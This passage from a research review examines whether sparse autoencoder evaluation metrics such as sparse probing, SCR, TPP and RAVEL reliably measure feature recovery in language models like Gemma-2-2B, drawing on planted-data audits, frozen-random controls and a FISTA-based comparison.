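- Sparse probing selects the few latents that best separate texts with some property, such as being in French, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. It uses five datasets.
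- The sae-probes metric does the same with 113 datasets and a more careful way of training the classifier.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that learned to recognize professions from data in which profession and gender always coincide. It switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession. The score is high if this harms that classifier but not those for other professions.
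- Automated interpretation uses one language model to describe a latent in words and another to predict from the description when the latent fires.
- RAVEL changes latents to alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks that its other attributes stay the same.

Chanin first measured noise by running each metric five times, with different random seeds, on the same autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. With sae-probes, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 between two single runs is reliable. With SCR and 10 latents switched off, the difference has to be 0.031, on an average score of 0.174. With TPP and 10 latents, the same calculation gives about 0.04, more than the average score of 0.025.

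Even a precise metric can measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested whether metrics rank autoencoders by their true quality. He trained 35 autoencoders on *SynthSAEBench*, using five designs at seven L0 settings, and built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP from planted features. The test could not cover automated interpretation and RAVEL because they need real text. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the 35 autoencoders agreed with the ranking by true quality. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

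| Metric | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best. It tracked MCC more closely than it tracked F1, even though MCC compares directions and sparse probing uses only the latents' values. Chanin's explanation is that sparse probing and MCC both tolerate latents that fire too often, whereas F1 penalizes them. Sparse probing also has a ceiling. With 16 latents and single features, almost every trained autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

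SCR failed a simpler test. Chanin scored the reference autoencoder described earlier, which represents 4,096 of the planted features perfectly. With 10 latents switched off, the standard setting, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Its missing features cannot explain this, because the SCR tasks used only features that it contains. The cause may be that SCR switches off a fixed number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, one or two latents represent the unwanted attribute, so switching off 10 also removes at least eight others. This would do less damage to a dictionary that spreads the attribute over many latents. It could also explain why better autoencoders score worse when SCR switches off 500 latents.

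SCR and TPP also gave strange results on a language model. Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, although reconstruction improved. With 10 latents switched off, SCR fell for two of the four autoencoders.

New designs usually differ only slightly from old ones, and these differences are hard to detect with any of the metrics. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance would, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

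The audit's correlations also come from planted data, so they may not hold on language models. On three modified versions of the benchmark, with five trained autoencoders each, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. For sparse probing, the correlation with MCC ranged from 0 to 1. Five autoencoders are too few for precise estimates, but sparse probing's good result on the standard version clearly doesn't guarantee a good result on language models. The case against SCR is stronger, because a sound metric should give a perfect dictionary a top score on any data, so one clear failure casts doubt on the metric.

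### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues examined how well an autoencoder can score on a language model when part of it stays random. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens. Besides ordinary autoencoders, they trained three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the constant terms learn.
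- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.
- With a frozen encoder, the matrix that reads the activations stays random. The thresholds and the dictionary's directions still learn.

Korznikov and colleagues compared restricted and fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, and the scores were close. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL. The three restricted scores do not all come from the same restricted version.

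| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched full training on every measure. The frozen decoder was nearly as good at probing but much worse at causal editing, and the reverse was true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across all layers and designs in the main comparison, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well, because each version had only three runs. The fully trained autoencoder's probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 between runs, so a true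 difference of 0.03 would often go undetected.

Explained variance distinguished full training from the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. It is also the score that tests on planted data have most clearly shown to be a poor measure of feature recovery.

The restricted versions can also learn more about features than their names suggest. If a direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start, its remaining component can have length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can point this component at any feature, giving the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random starting direction, which rules out close recovery but not substantial partial alignment. When they raised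 the required cosine to 0.95, which lowers the possible alignment to about 0.31, causal editing still scored 0.68 and one-latent probing 0.64.

The frozen decoder is a weak test of metrics that never use the decoder. Chanin took a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent had another's direction. The sparse probing score only changed from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, because both depend only on when the latents fire. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The frozen encoder is a more relevant control for probing and interpretation, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretation.

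The causal test is probably uninformative on two of the three layers. The RAVEL score averages two measures, one of whether an edit changed the intended attribute and one of whether it left the other attributes unchanged. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the restricted versions scored 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.53 and 0.48 to 0.52. The edits may hardly have worked for any version, in which case the similar scores are no evidence that random parts are as good as learned ones.

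Chanin also tested an autoencoder with random weights, adjusting only the threshold to give a realistic L0. It scored well below the trained autoencoder on all six metrics. But its accuracy on sparse probing with five latents was 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing. The random autoencoder could achieve about two thirds of the trained one's gain over guessing because, among thousands of random latents, a few will correlate with almost any property.

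None of this shows that fully trained autoencoders learned the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders. If a restricted autoencoder can score well on a metric, the metric does not require accurate recovery, so a good score cannot establish that the features were recovered accurately. Stricter tests may be more informative. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with frozen random directions do worse than fully trained ones when researchers try to control a model's behavior on a specific task by changing a few latents.

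### Language models with random weights

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders produce features even from transformers with random weights. A random network still tends to give a word similar activations wherever it occurs, so a latent can respond to one word or a group of words. A person could easily describe such a latent, but it would reflect the text rather than anything the model had learned.

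Some measures described in earlier sections do separate trained networks from random ones, such as whether latents reappear across training runs on GPT-2 and whether single latents detect board facts in the chess network. They are therefore better candidates than interpretation scores for testing whether a toy result holds in language models.

Planted-feature experiments seldom include a comparable control. The closest is the test on data without many features that a reader suggested to Conjecture.

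### Solving for the values on each input

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a method that did well on planted data would also do well on language models. The method, a classical one that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates, had learned better directions than sparse autoencoders on planted data with few features. A language model's true directions are unknown, so the researchers compared how well a classifier could label texts from each method's output. They used eight datasets, with dictionaries of 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B.

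| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Alternating method | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the alternating method beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It beat raw activations on six of the eight, but by only 0.2 points on average. The experiment also shows that solving for the values on each input is practical with a dictionary of this size.

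The planted data did not give a clear prediction for Gemma-2-2B, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues say it led them to expect this order. The order on planted data depended on the number of planted features. With up to 500, classifiers were more accurate on unseen combinations when they used the alternating method's output (92%) than when they used raw activations (83%), but this reversed with thousands of features. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is closer to the larger experiments, which would suggest that raw activations should give higher accuracy on Gemma-2-2B. However, those experiments may have had too little training data.

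The comparison also doesn't test the main diagnosis, that the learned directions are more at fault than the encoder. On the language models, the alternating method differed from the autoencoder in both its dictionary and how it found values, so either could explain the improvement. Running FISTA with the TopK autoencoder's dictionary would separate the two effects. Earlier work on reconstruction errors in Gemma 2 offers some indirect support for the diagnosis, since a better way of choosing latents reduced the unexplained part of the error only slightly.

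Accuracy is a weak sign of recovery here, because raw activations did almost as well as the best method even though they do not separate features at all. The most distinctive failure on planted data occurred with new combinations of familiar features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out such combinations in natural text.

### What a convincing transfer study would measure

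Shi and colleagues point out that carrying a conclusion over from planted data to a trained network requires checking how the network's features are distributed and represented, which is unknown. Researchers can still test whether the conclusions hold, but they would have to write down their predictions from the planted data before looking at the language model.

Showing that a ranking of designs on toy models predicts their ranking on language models takes more than a handful of designs. With five, a random ranking has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the ranking on language models in 5 of 120 cases, or 4%, and at least 0.8 in 7%. So five designs could provide evidence of transfer only if the two rankings were almost identical. The designs would also need similar tuning in both settings, since different training details may explain why two teams got opposite results for Matryoshka.

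The measure of success on the language model matters just as much. The best available tests are tasks whose answer is partly known. For example, researchers built a supervised dictionary in GPT-2 Small for sentences with names. Autoencoders with frozen parts and language models with random weights would show how high a score can be without the features in question. Researchers could also train the partly frozen autoencoders on planted data, where they can measure recovery directly. They could then tell how much recovery a given score implies, at least for that data generator.

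A single generator would not be enough, because several could match what researchers can measure on a language model, such as how often latents fire together and how reconstruction improves with L0, and still differ in their true features. A prediction deserves more confidence if all of these generators produce it. If their predictions differ, the language model's results could help rule out some of the generators. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly suggest building generators from different theories of how models represent features and comparing how autoencoders train on each.

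Predictions about the effect of a change would be more informative than rankings. In the earlier work on a wrongly chosen L0, for example, the measure that identified the correct L0 on planted data also favored the L0 with the best probing results on language models. To test the diagnosis about new combinations in the same way, researchers could train autoencoders on English and French texts about law and medicine but leave out the French legal texts. They could then check whether the latents for French and for law both fire on the omitted texts, and whether FISTA with the same dictionary does any better.
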